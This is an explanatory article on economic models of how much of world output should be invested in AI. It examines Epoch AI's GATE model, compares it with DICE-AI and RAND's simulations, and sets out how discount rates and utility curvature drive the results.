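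The default values make this kind of growth very fast. If AI could perform every task without extra running time, the cheapest mix of digital workers that does as much as one person would need about 5×10^21 operations a year, which roughly $5,000 worth of chips could perform at 2025 prices. An average worker earns about $14,000 a year. Chips worth $17 trillion would match the entire human workforce and raise world output by at least 57 percent, or $63 trillion a year. About $5 trillion worth of those chips would wear out each year.

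Without adjustment costs, a dollar split between chips and ordinary capital in the best proportion would earn around 85 percent a year after wear. Under the planner's rule for consumption growth, that return implies growth of about 55 percent a year. Adjustment costs lower this figure, while better chips and software raise it. Digital workers also take time to become cheap. When AI can first do every task, it can do the hardest ones only by running for as long as possible, and matching one person across all tasks takes about 10,000 times more compute.

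The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, objects to the idea that labor accumulates. A digital worker is a running copy of a program, and a firm can switch it off in the evening. In his view, algorithms and specialized machinery are what accumulate. Erdil and colleagues themselves call labor accumulation a metaphor, and the arithmetic is the same either way. But the objection is useful because it highlights that the planner has to keep replacing this labor force as the chips wear out.

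A fixed factor would slow growth, but not soon. If μ were 0.05, in line with the small share of income that natural resources earn today, increasing both labor and capital a thousandfold would still raise output about 700-fold.

### The missing growth in productivity

GATE holds general productivity, A, constant, so AI in the model can do more of the world's existing work but can't discover better drugs, materials or production methods that would raise the output of everything else. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of AI that many economists find most interesting, and that it may make their results too conservative. They left it out because including it could make growth accelerate without limit, and their method can't handle unbounded future consumption.

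The same simplification removes ordinary technological progress, and this has the opposite effect on the investment share. In GATE, a world that builds no more AI hardly gets richer. In reality, people in 2045 will probably be richer than people today even if AI disappoints, so they will value an extra gain from AI less. With GATE's utility curvature of η = 1.45, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would make a given percentage gain in consumption twenty years from now worth about 16 percent less. AI's effect on research could be much larger than this modest correction, so the simplification as a whole probably understates the payoff.

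### How the computer finds the best plan

Each year the planner faces the constraint

consumption + compute + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ Y

The AI investment share is the sum of the three middle items divided by Y. At GATE's starting values, these items are $200 billion, $100 billion and $5 billion, together a little under 0.3 percent of world output. But according to Epoch AI's documentation, the model is solved for whatever spending maximizes wellbeing, so the first simulated year can look quite different from the real one.

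Output is split five ways each year, which takes four decisions because the fifth share is whatever remains. One more decision splits compute between training and running AI models. Over 160 years that makes 800 numbers, too many for an exact solution. The computer starts with a guess for each number, calculates total wellbeing, and works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would increase it. It then adjusts all the numbers a little and repeats until further changes hardly help or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. This method is called gradient descent, and neural networks are trained in much the same way.

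GATE simulates 160 years but normally reports only the first 80. It includes the later 80 because a planner who knew the world would end in year 80 would stop investing well before then. Years after 160 carry about 0.05 percent of the total weight at the default discount rate, so leaving them out has little effect.

Such a search can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best. Erdil and colleagues therefore compare each result with a simpler plan with far fewer decisions. If the simpler plan does better, the search has missed the best plan. Even with this check, according to the documentation, the search becomes unreliable for some parameter values.

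The planner also has perfect foresight. In 2025 it knows that full automation is possible, how much compute it takes, and how quickly research spending will take effect. People deciding whether to build a data center don't know any of this. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty about whether AI can automate everything and accounted for research benefits that firms don't capture, the initial share fell to around 15 percent.

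Golub points out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution as the planner, except that they would not fully account for the benefits of research that spill over to others. The high share therefore doesn't seem to result simply from assuming a planner, which real economies don't have.

### The figures of March and June 2025

Epoch AI has published three figures for the optimal share, and they measure slightly different things.

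| Date | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2025 | may exceed 10% of world GDP | investment in compute, at some point in the simulation |
| March 21, 2025 | 20%, "nearly $20T/year" | all AI development, immediately, with default settings |
| June 20, 2025 | 24%, $25 trillion | all AI investment in 2025, with default settings |

The *GATE* announcement of March describes the 10 percent as about 50 times the level at the time. That implies a starting share of about 0.2 percent, which is consistent with the model's default of $200 billion.

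The dollar amounts and percentages are slightly inconsistent. With the default world output of $110 trillion, 20 percent would be $22 trillion and 24 percent would be $26 trillion. The June figures imply an output of about $105 trillion, which also appears once in the technical paper. Neither publication explains why the initial share rose from 20 to 24 percent in three months. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the model's results and actual spending.

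### Why the spending comes first

Very little of the first year's spending produces anything that year. Training has to pass a threshold before it automates more tasks, and research improves chips and software only gradually. The planner spends anyway because each year's compute adds to the training total and each year's hardware makes further expansion cheaper.

Adjustment costs make the second effect stronger than it looks. Building early makes the later expansion less abrupt, so the planner doesn't have to multiply a small stock quickly at very high prices.

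Expanding the stock of chips this quickly is still very expensive because the documented starting stock is so small. If all of the first year's $25 trillion went to hardware, it would buy chips with an ordinary price of about $55 billion, and the rest would go to adjustment costs. Half the money would buy $45 billion worth. On these settings, doubling the AI share from 12 to 24 percent of world output therefore buys about a fifth more chips in the first year.

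The five largest American technology companies probably bought several times $55 billion worth of AI chips in 2025 with less than a sixtieth of the money spent in GATE. So the headline share depends heavily on how GATE prices a rapid expansion from an unrealistically small base. Correcting the base would not necessarily lower the share, because cheaper chips are also a better investment.

### What the spending displaces

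The world saves about 27 percent of its output, or $30 trillion a year. In GATE, ordinary capital is worth $450 trillion and wears out at 6.5 percent a year, so maintaining it takes about $29 trillion of new investment a year. If another $25 trillion goes to AI, the world has to consume less or let its ordinary capital shrink.

One way to fund the AI investment is for people to consume less. Consumption would have to fall by a third, from 73 to 49 percent of output, to leave ordinary investment untouched. The other way is to let buildings, roads and machines deteriorate, which, according to the March announcement, is largely where the money comes from.

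Within the model this is cheap. If total saving stayed at 27 percent, less than $5 trillion would remain for ordinary capital. The stock would shrink by about 5.5 percent in the first year, and output would fall by about 1.9 percent, or $2 trillion. The planner could rebuild later without paying much extra, because GATE treats ordinary capital more leniently than chips. Adding 25 percent to the stock in a year costs only an eighth more than the ordinary price. (The documentation says that someone who invests an amount equal to the whole stock in one year loses about 70 percent of it to adjustment costs. By the model's own formula, the loss is 27 percent.)

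GATE's planner would cut ordinary investment even if there were no AI. Capital earns 35 percent of output, or 8.6 percent a year on a capital stock of $450 trillion, which leaves about 2 percent after depreciation. That is below the planner's 5 percent discount rate, so in an economy with no productivity growth, the planner would let capital run down until it earned more. Some of the money that goes into AI in the first year is therefore money the planner would have taken out of buildings and machines anyway.

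In GATE, ordinary capital helps to produce output in general but has no special role in the AI buildout. In reality, data centers need power stations, transmission lines and factories, and a world that stopped maintaining these would soon have trouble running its chips.

### The argument from labor income

Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the investment mainly by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. Full automation would let AI do their work, and much of that income would go to AI. Achieving full automation sooner adds years of this value, so spending a very large sum upfront can be worthwhile.

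They refer to work by Sevilla and colleagues for the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) starts from a somewhat higher labor income of about $60 trillion. It argues that capturing even a fraction of this sum each year would justify investing trillions of dollars, even without faster growth. It adds that bringing full automation forward could be worth a substantial part of world output, because growth might then be ten times faster or more.

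A simple calculation supports the first claim. Suppose investors capture a tenth of $60 trillion each year, starting ten years from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that income is worth about $73 trillion today. Investors who demand 15 percent a year would still value it at about $9 trillion. An investment of several trillion dollars would therefore be profitable if they were sure of the outcome. But that investment would be spread over the whole project, whereas GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in the first year alone.

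Investing that much is justified only if it brings full automation sooner. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, having it in ten years instead of eleven is worth about $30 trillion today at GATE's discount rate. The figure falls to about $21 trillion if we also account for extra consumption being worth less to people who already consume more.

Spending $25 trillion on hardware in the first year, instead of $200 billion, would put the chip stock a little over one year ahead. The stock would grow about sixfold during the year instead of roughly doubling, so it would end up three times as large. Reaching full automation in ten years, as in the scenario worked out earlier, requires the stock to grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year, and at that rate it takes a little over a year to triple.

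By this rough estimate, the planner spends $25 trillion for a gain worth $20–35 trillion, which helps explain why the optimal investment in GATE is so large. The result is also fragile, because the last few trillion dollars would be a poor investment if full automation were worth less, were further away, or were brought forward by less time. For example, if full automation were twenty years away, having it a year sooner would be worth $18 trillion, before allowing for people being richer by then.

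Labor income is an imperfect measure of the potential gain from AI. When AI takes over a job at the same cost, the AI's owner gains the wage and the worker loses it, so the planner counts only the additional output, including whatever the displaced worker goes on to produce. The first digital worker adds output worth about one wage, so the two measures agree at first, but they diverge as the number of digital workers grows. With as many digital workers as people, output would rise by some $63 trillion, more than all current labor income, while the pay for each unit of work would fall. Investors therefore can't count on earning today's wage for each of billions of digital workers, but society might gain more than that.

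### How far the authors trust the numbers

Epoch AI has never presented 20 or 24 percent as a recommendation. In its March announcement, it lists the immediate 20 percent among the model's unrealistic predictions, which it attributes partly to the model leaving out the cost of robots. It asks readers to treat the results as a qualitative description. According to the documentation, the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

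The most striking of these results is 23 percent growth in world output in 2027. It astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it "extremely unlikely" and the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible". World output has normally grown by about 3 percent a year, and nobody has invested anything like $25 trillion. The prediction depends on that investment, so ordinary growth in 2027 won't refute GATE's account of the technology. A fairer test would be to run the model with actual spending and compare the automation it predicts with what firms report.

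Potlogea and Ho looked for reasons why actual investment is so much lower than in GATE. They first considered that AI firms capture only part of the benefits of their research, but adding the R&D wedge barely changed investment in 2025. This is a weak test, partly because the wedge applies only to research, although the same problem affects hardware if customers keep most of the gains. GATE's returns to research spending also diminish so steeply that counting only a tenth of each research dollar lowers the planner's return on the next dollar by just 28 percent, whereas capturing only a tenth of the benefits would lower a firm's return by 90 percent.

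They also mention future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors, but say they can't identify the main cause. They still regard the simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while noting that possible harms from AI development count against investing more.

Part of their case is that GATE attracts criticism from both sides. Skeptics say that it ignores slow adoption, robotics and market power. Some AI researchers find it too cautious because it leaves out general productivity and doesn't allow AI to improve its own software explosively unless the whole economy booms too. Nobody has shown that these opposing errors cancel out.

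GATE could be wrong about the next few years and still be right about the direction of growth. If adoption takes ten years longer than in GATE, output might still accelerate dramatically in the 2040s. The investment share for 2025 is harder to defend, because it depends on what one more dollar achieves now, and a ten-year delay cuts the value of each year gained by about 40 percent.

The simulated spending for 2025 also depends heavily on what happens after full automation, since at the default discount rate the planner places more than a third of its total weight on the years after 2045. According to the documentation, GATE's predictions are probably poor for the period close to full automation and beyond. For example, the planner stops training AI once every human task is automated, which assumes that further training would bring no benefit.

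GATE's conclusion about timing still holds. If automation is valuable, slow to achieve and responsive to spending, investment should rise well before the revenue that pays for it. This is a reason to invest more than current AI sales would justify, but it doesn't determine how much more. Spending in 2026 is a little under 0.9 percent of world output. Investing ahead of revenue is consistent with an optimum of 2 percent, which would make current spending less than half of what it should be, and with an optimum of 0.5 percent, which would make it too high.

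## Other models in which the AI share is chosen or varied

One other model closely resembles GATE. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, and solved for the share of world output that a planner should invest in AI. Their main estimates are much lower than GATE's. In 2100, the optimal share is 3.3 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology and 5.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution. If the world limits warming to 2°C, the shares rise to 3.7 and 12.7 percent.

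These results contradict GATE less than they seem to, because GATE's 20–24 percent is for 2025, not 2100. In the industrial revolution scenario, Ye and colleagues' data imply that the optimal share is already between 9 and 19 percent in 2025.

### How DICE-AI works

Every five years, starting in 2020, the planner in DICE-AI divides output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment. AI capital and AI workers together produce "AI output", which nobody consumes but which makes the rest of the economy more productive:

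y = B × K_AI^0.34 × L_AI^0.66

K_AI is AI capital, L_AI is the number of AI workers and B is the level of technology in the AI sector. AI workers always make up 0.3 percent of the labor force, so AI never takes over the work of developing AI. Doubling AI capital therefore raises AI output by only 27 percent, and increasing AI capital tenfold slightly more than doubles AI output.

AI output has two effects. The first is to speed up the growth of general productivity, A:

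growth rate of A = ordinary growth + θ × (y − y₀) × A^(−β)

Here β is a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, not the discount rate. The constant θ sets the strength of the effect, and y₀ is the AI output the world would get by keeping AI investment at its 2020 share of 0.31 percent. Only AI output beyond y₀ adds to growth. In the information technology scenario, β is 3.1, and each doubling of productivity cuts the effect of a given amount of AI output on growth by 88 percent. In the industrial revolution scenario, β is 2 and the cut is 75 percent. If this were AI's only effect, the optimal share would fall over time, because the same spending would add less and less to growth.

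The second effect is automation. Final output is

Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

and AI output raises γ, capital's share of income, from 0.30 toward a ceiling of 0.34 in the information technology scenario or 0.40 in the other. On its own, this effect would make the optimal share rise over time. Ye and colleagues explain the rise by the gradual way in which automation unfolds. The formula supplies another reason, since a higher γ is worth more to an economy with more capital per person. In 2020 the world had about $38,000 of capital per person, and raising γ by one percentage point would have increased output by 3.7 percent. With five times as much capital, it would increase output by 5.4 percent.

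The strength of the automation effect depends partly on the units chosen for capital per person, which is a weakness of the formula. These percentages hold if capital per person is in thousands of dollars, as is usual in DICE. In millions of dollars, the same rise in γ would reduce output by about 3 percent.

Together the two effects make the optimal share fall at first and rise later.

Ye and colleagues choose the remaining parameters to produce growth they consider plausible. In the information technology scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.265 percent over the decade to 2030, half of a central estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Output per person then grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century, compared with 1.8 percent in 2100 without AI. In the industrial revolution scenario, growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. They base this on an estimate that three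 past industrial revolutions each multiplied growth by 2.1 to 2.5.

In both scenarios, therefore, the modelers assume the growth and work backwards to how much of it a dollar of AI investment produces, rather than starting from evidence about that effect. GATE's estimates of the effect are shaky, but they at least start from the price of chips and the pace of software research.

The starting figure for investment is also weak. Ye and colleagues take Stanford University's total value of financial deals involving private AI companies and multiply it by 1.9 to allow for spending by governments and listed technology firms. This gives $420 billion for 2020. Some of those deals only changed who owned a company, so the figure doesn't measure spending on hardware, data centers and research.

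### The optimal share in 2025, 2050 and 2100

The optimal share in the information technology scenario is about 2.1 percent of world output in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100 if there is no climate damage. The shares are lower under weak climate policy, at 2.0 and 3.3 percent, because warming reduces future output and therefore the return on AI capital.

The effect is much larger in the industrial revolution scenario, where weak climate policy leads to 4.2°C of warming by 2100 and the optimal share is 5.1 percent instead of 12.7 percent. Part of the drop probably occurs because the planner in this scenario can't tighten climate policy, so investing less in AI, which uses a lot of energy, is one of the few ways left to limit warming. The 5.1 percent thus reflects weak climate policy as much as the value of AI. GATE has no climate damage, so 12.7 percent is the fairer figure to compare with it.

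The abstract and the main text agree on these numbers, except for one confusing sentence in which Ye and colleagues report that climate policy raises the share in the information technology scenario to 3.64 percent "by 2050" and 3.66 percent "by 2100". Both figures almost certainly refer to 2100, the first under an optimal carbon tax and the second under the 2°C limit. Their appendix implies AI investment of about $6 trillion in 2050. If that were 3.64 percent of output, world output would be $170 trillion, only about a quarter more than the $135 trillion in 2020.

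The paper shows the optimal share for the early decades only in charts, but an appendix table allows a rough estimate. The table lists yearly spending on cutting emissions and the ratio of that spending to AI investment, so dividing the first by the second gives AI investment. In the information technology scenario, this is about $4 trillion in 2030, a little over 2 percent of world output.

In the industrial revolution scenario, the table lists $40 billion for cutting emissions in 2025 and a ratio of 0.002, which implies AI investment of $20 trillion. Both numbers are heavily rounded, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from $14 trillion to $30 trillion. World output in the model is about $155 trillion in 2025 at purchasing power parity (which values output in poorer countries more highly than market exchange rates do), so the AI share is between 9 and 19 percent. For 2030, the same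 method gives 9–15 percent under the 2°C limit.

The main text supports a figure of this size. Ye and colleagues report that in the first periods AI draws so much money from the rest of the economy that ordinary capital wears out faster than people replace it. The same happens in GATE.

### Why the two models differ

| | GATE, default settings | DICE-AI, like information technology | DICE-AI, like an industrial revolution |
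|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal AI share of world output, early years | 20–24% in 2025 | about 2% in 2030 | 9–19% in 2025 |
| Growth | 23% in 2027 | 2.1% per person in 2100 | 4.1% per person in 2100 |
| What AI can automate | every task | capital's share rises to 34% at most | capital's share rises to 40% at most |
| Productivity growth outside AI | none | yes, and AI speeds it up | yes, and AI speeds it up |
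| Extra cost of building AI capital quickly | very high | none | none |
| Yearly wear of AI capital | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Discount rate | 5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Curvature of utility | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Time steps and horizon | yearly for 160 years, first 80 reported | five-yearly from 2020, results to 2100 | five-yearly from 2020, results to 2100 |

The size of the payoff explains most of the gap between GATE and the information technology scenario. The best evidence comes from DICE-AI, whose two scenarios have the same planner, AI sector and costs, and differ only in how strongly AI affects the economy. That difference raises the early share from about 2 percent of output to roughly 10 percent or more.

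Full automation makes the payoff in GATE even larger because growth can then continue through capital accumulation alone. In DICE-AI, people remain essential, and doubling ordinary capital raises output by only 32 percent even at the 40 percent ceiling. Growth therefore still depends on new ideas, which keep getting harder to find.

The difference in time preferences has the opposite effect. DICE-AI's planner is far more patient than GATE's, with a discount rate of 1.1 percent, the average recommendation in a survey of economists. GATE's default settings only allow rates from 3 to 7 percent.

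Suppose an innovation brings a permanent productivity gain that adds $1 to output this year and grows with the economy at 2.5 percent a year. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the innovation is worth about $77 to DICE-AI's planner and $19 to GATE's. With GATE's preferences, DICE-AI's early share in the industrial revolution scenario would probably be several times smaller. DICE-AI reaches a large share with a moderate payoff because its planner is patient, whereas GATE's planner is impatient but invests heavily because the payoff is enormous.

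The effect of adjustment costs is less clear. DICE-AI has none, although capital can't move between AI and the rest of the economy once it is built. If the planner invests $20 trillion a year for one five-year step, the world ends up with roughly $100 trillion of AI capital, compared with less than $1 trillion in 2020. No industry could expand that fast. GATE's adjustment costs rule out such a jump, but they also make whatever the planner does build more expensive. Adding realistic adjustment costs to DICE-AI would slow the buildout, but it might not reduce spending by the same proportion.

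The length of the simulation explains little. Both models look far enough ahead to include most of what their planners care about.

### RAND's simulations, where the share is an input

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) treats the AI share as one of the uncertain parameters. The report compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers. It covers 2025 to 2045 in an advanced economy modeled on the United States. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges.

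One of these parameters is the share of GDP spent on computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent and stays constant within each run. The lower limit is based on worldwide spending on cloud services in late 2024, which was about 0.36 percent of world output. The upper limit represents something like a wartime effort and, like Cotra's 1 percent cap, is a judgment about what a society might be willing to spend.

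In Agent World, the hardware share determines how many AI agents there are:

number of agents = χ × stock of computing hardware

The factor χ is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of hardware can support, and its highest value is 1,000 times its lowest. The stock of hardware grows as more money is invested and as prices fall. If prices fall by 15 percent a year, as assumed, a dollar buys 26 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025.

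GDP grows by an average of 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World. By 2045 the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy. To find out which parameters drive the difference, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict it, then shuffled the values of one parameter at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. The most important parameter was χ. The hardware share and the research ability of AI agents were also strong predictors.

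This ranking is unsurprising because the number of agents is proportional to χ and also rises with the hardware share. The ranking also depends on the ranges over which the parameters vary. The hardware share would have looked much less important if it had varied only between 1 and 3 percent.

The simulations also can't show which share is best, because they measure success by GDP. In Agent World, more hardware means more agents and more output, and the forgone consumption isn't counted as a loss, so the highest share allowed will always look best, whether the limit is 10 percent or 30. In Tool World, the stock of hardware appears in neither the production equation nor the research equation. AI tools make researchers more productive by a fixed amount, however much hardware there is, so the best share is zero.

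A welfare comparison in the report has the same problem, because it uses the present value of output, not consumption. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need other advantages, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to match Agent World. If an economy growing by 2 percent a year spent 10 percent of GDP on hardware for twenty years, the cost at the report's 8 percent discount rate would be almost 1.2 times current GDP, about as much as the lower estimate of Agent World's advantage.

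The simulations are more useful for estimating the value of getting AI sooner. In the median run, if AI agents become able to replicate a year earlier, the gain is worth 60 percent of annual GDP. This is an overestimate, because the method brings all output growth forward by a year, including growth unrelated to AI. Ordinary growth of 1.8 percent a year would by itself be worth about 20 percent of GDP, so AI accounts for closer to 40 percent. In GATE, reaching full automation in ten years instead of eleven is worth roughly a quarter of a year's output, which is broadly similar.

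The optimal share also depends on how much spending it would take to bring forward the date at which agents can first replicate. The simulations don't show this, because they draw that date at random between 2026 and 2030, regardless of how much the economy spends.

In simulation runs where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World's growth advantage exceeds 25 percentage points by 2045, but it is small where they make up less than a quarter. This suggests that returns may rise sharply beyond a threshold, in which case a planner might do best to spend either very little or enough to cross it. However, the runs with many AI researchers also have favorable values of χ, which no government or company can choose, so the results don't show what a given economy would gain by spending more.

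### Forecasts without an investment decision

GATE and DICE-AI appear to be the only models so far that solve for an optimal AI share of world output. Cunningham's draft survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), compares fourteen forecasts, whose estimates of extra growth range from less than 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. Among these, it gives an optimal level of investment only for GATE.

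Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI sector could account for 8–39 percent of output by 2030, which is different from the optimal share of output to invest in AI. They start with what firms invest and infer the growth that would justify it, the reverse of GATE's approach. This assumes that the firms' expectations are accurate, as Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13* points out.

Most of the other forecasts leave out the cost of achieving AI's benefits, but they still imply a limit on worthwhile spending. Cunningham reports Acemoglu's upper estimate as a 0.71 percent rise in US productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. If each year's gain is permanent, the values worked out above make it worth about 1.3 percent of a year's GDP to a planner with GATE's preferences and 5.5 percent to one with DICE-AI's. Spending more than that each year would cost more than the gain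 is worth, and the optimal share would be lower still if returns to spending diminish. Even this cautious forecast could therefore justify the 2.4 percent of US GDP that five technology firms are spending in 2026, but only for a very patient planner.

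## How discounting and the taste for smooth consumption set the share

How much a planner invests depends on two preferences, patience and the curvature of utility, η. The curvature largely determines whether expecting to be richer raises or lowers saving. High returns reward saving, but people who expect to be rich gain less from an extra dollar later.

### The return an investment has to earn

If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the planner's rule for consumption growth can be rearranged to give the return at which an investment just breaks even:

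required return = β + η × g

Here β compensates for waiting, and ηg compensates for receiving the money when people are richer. Governments use this formula to judge public projects. *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate* (Moore and Vining, 2018) recommends using a β of 1 percent, an η of 1.35 and expected growth of 2 percent for the United States. These values give a rate of 3.7 percent, which the paper rounds to 3.5.

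The faster AI makes consumption grow, the more the next dollar of investment has to earn. With GATE's β of 5 percent and η of 1.45, the required return is 7.9 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year, 19.5 percent if it grows by 10 percent, and 34 percent if it grows by 20 percent.

### Saving when returns stay high

The effect on saving is easiest to see in the Y = AK economy described earlier, where output is proportional to capital and returns never fall. Each dollar of capital has to produce enough to replace its own wear, δ, and pay the return r, so output is (r + δ) times the capital stock. For the stock to grow at rate g, investment has to be (g + δ) times the stock. The share of output invested is therefore

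saving share = (g + δ) / (r + δ), where g = (r − β) / η

With a return of 30 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and depreciation of 6.5 percent, a planner with an η of 1.45 wants growth of 17 percent a year and invests 65 percent of output. If η is 3, growth is 8 percent and the share is 41 percent. If η is 6, growth is 4 percent and the share is 29 percent.

| Return after wear | η = 1 | η = 1.45 | η = 3 | η = 6 |
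|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 60% | 49% | 44% |
| 30% | 86% | 65% | 41% | 29% |
| 100% | 95% | 68% | 36% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% | 33% | 17% |

As the return rises without limit, the share approaches 1/η. Higher returns raise the share in the first two columns but lower it in the last two, because the planner there wants only a little more growth and more productive capital can supply it with a smaller part of output. With these values of β and δ, the effect reverses at an η of about 1.8, not far above GATE's default.

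The discount rate matters much less here. With a 30 percent return and an η of 1.45, raising β from 3 to 7 percent lowers the share only from 69 to 61 percent.

These figures cover all investment, including factories, housing and power stations as well as AI. They also describe an economy that machines can already run without people, so they don't give the best AI share for 2025 or 2026. They still show how much η affects what happens after full automation. Without adjustment costs, GATE's initial return of about 85 percent implies explosive growth of 55 percent a year with an η of 1.45, but growth of 27 percent with an η of 3 and 13 percent with an η of 6, neither of which counts as explosive.

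### What a distant gain is worth today

Before automation, the planner has to pay now for a gain that comes later, so both preferences matter. Suppose AI will bring a gain of $50 trillion, about a year of the world's labor income, ten years from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain is worth about $30 trillion today, but only if consumption does not grow over those ten years. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year and η is 1.45, the required return is 19.5 percent and the gain is worth about $7 trillion.

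| Growth of consumption over the ten years | η = 1 | η = 1.45 | η = 3 | η = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 trillion | $30 trillion | $30 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 2% a year | $25 trillion | $23 trillion | $17 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 10% a year | $11 trillion | $7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $0.08 trillion |

The earlier estimate that reaching full automation a year sooner is worth about $21 trillion assumes that consumption stays at today's level until then. This is hard to reconcile with GATE's own results, in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. If partial automation makes people rich first, reaching full automation sooner is worth much less. The case for spending early then depends more on the first stage of automation, when people are still fairly poor.

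A high η also means that giving up consumption reduces wellbeing more. If AI spending pushed consumption down from 73 to 49 percent of output, the last dollar given up would reduce wellbeing 1.8 times as much as losing a dollar does now with an η of 1.45, 3.3 times as much with an η of 3, and 11 times as much with an η of 6. GATE's planner avoids much of this loss by letting buildings and machines run down instead.

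Epoch AI's documentation gives no results for other values of β or η, so it is unclear how much the 24 percent share would change. (Anyone who tries other values in the interactive version should follow its advice to change the settings slightly and see whether the result jumps, which would suggest that the search has failed.) But it is possible to calculate an upper limit. Suppose that without AI, consumption would stay at today's level, and that a constant sacrifice for T years buys unlimited consumption from then on. If η is above 1, even unlimited consumption has a finite value, because each further dollar adds so little. The largest fraction of consumption, s, that the planner would give up satisfies

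(1 − s)^(1−η) = 1 / (1 − e^(−βT))

As a share of output, with GATE's discount rate, this comes to:

| Years of sacrifice | η = 1.45 | η = 3 | η = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 47% | 15% | 6% |
| 30 | 31% | 9% | 4% |

The best share would be lower than these limits, probably much lower, because no real investment makes unlimited consumption possible and a smaller sum might achieve nearly as much. With an η of 1.45, preferences hardly constrain the planner. With an η of 3, taking 24 percent of output from consumption would be barely acceptable for ten years and far too much for twenty. Even with an η of 6, the planner might give up several percent of output a year, well above the 0.9 percent that the large cloud companies are spending in 2026. A strong taste for smooth consumption could therefore rule out GATE's headline figure without establishing that present spending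 is high enough.

### GATE's discount rate

*GATE* cites two sources for its default β of 5 percent and its permitted range of 3–7 percent. *“Just give me a number!” Practical values for the social discount rate* (Moore, Boardman and colleagues, 2004) recommends a rate of 3.5 percent for public projects whose effects last less than fifty years and that don't crowd out private investment. *Theory and Practice in the Choice of Social Discount Rate* (Zhuang, Liang and colleagues, 2007) reports that developed countries use rates of 3–7 percent.

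Both sources are about discounting money, whereas GATE's β discounts wellbeing. A discount rate for money normally includes an allowance for people being richer later, the ηg in the required return. GATE uses the whole rate as β, so its utility function makes that allowance a second time. The parameter table also confuses the two kinds of discounting, since it calls β the "consumption discount rate" but explains it with an example about utility.

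The empirical studies that Zhuang and colleagues survey suggest a discount rate of 1–3 percent for wellbeing alone. If 5 percent is the right discount rate for money and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, then β should be 5 − 2.9, or 2.1 percent, which is lower than GATE allows.

GATE's default discount rate is too high, and this error reduces its large investment share. At a discount rate of 2.1 percent, wellbeing twenty years from now counts for 66 percent as much as wellbeing today, compared with 37 percent at GATE's default. A planner with the lower rate would also maintain ordinary capital instead of letting it run down.

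The higher rate is partly defensible because GATE leaves out ordinary productivity growth, and extra discounting can stand in for it. But the gains from AI would grow along with the rest of the economy, so the extra discounting should be (η − 1) × g, or 0.9 percentage points, rather than the full 2.9. That would put β at 3 percent, the lowest value GATE permits.

Most economists who specialize in discounting prefer even lower values. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 of them what rate governments should use for wellbeing in the very long term. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, which is also the rate in DICE-AI. The respondents disagreed more about the components of the discount rate for money than about the rate itself. More than three quarters found 2 percent acceptable, although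 only a minority gave answers that fit the formula β + ηg.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower rate for distant years. As Moore and Vining explain, the planner should average the weights that different rates imply, not the rates themselves. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, wellbeing fifty years from now gets a weight of either 61 or 8 percent. The average weight is 34 percent, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1 percent. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls toward 1 percent.

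### The evidence on η

Economists often estimate η by measuring how much faster consumption grows when people expect a higher real interest rate. This response, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, equals 1/η in the planner's rule. If η is 2, the elasticity is 0.5, and an extra percentage point of return raises consumption growth by half a point.

*Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. The average was 0.5, but estimates varied widely by country, with 0.9 in Japan, 0.6 in the United States and 0.1 in Sweden. The elasticity was higher in richer countries and in countries where more people own stocks. One explanation is that poor households spend most of their money on necessities, which they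 can't easily postpone.

GATE starts from the American average, which implies an η of about 1.7. Erdil and colleagues then lower it because the simulated world grows rich quickly. The paper's text gives 1.5, also the value in a widely used business-cycle model, but GATE's default setting is 1.45. The adjustment for growth is questionable, because differences between rich and poor countries today don't show that people in any one country become more flexible about when they consume as their incomes rise.

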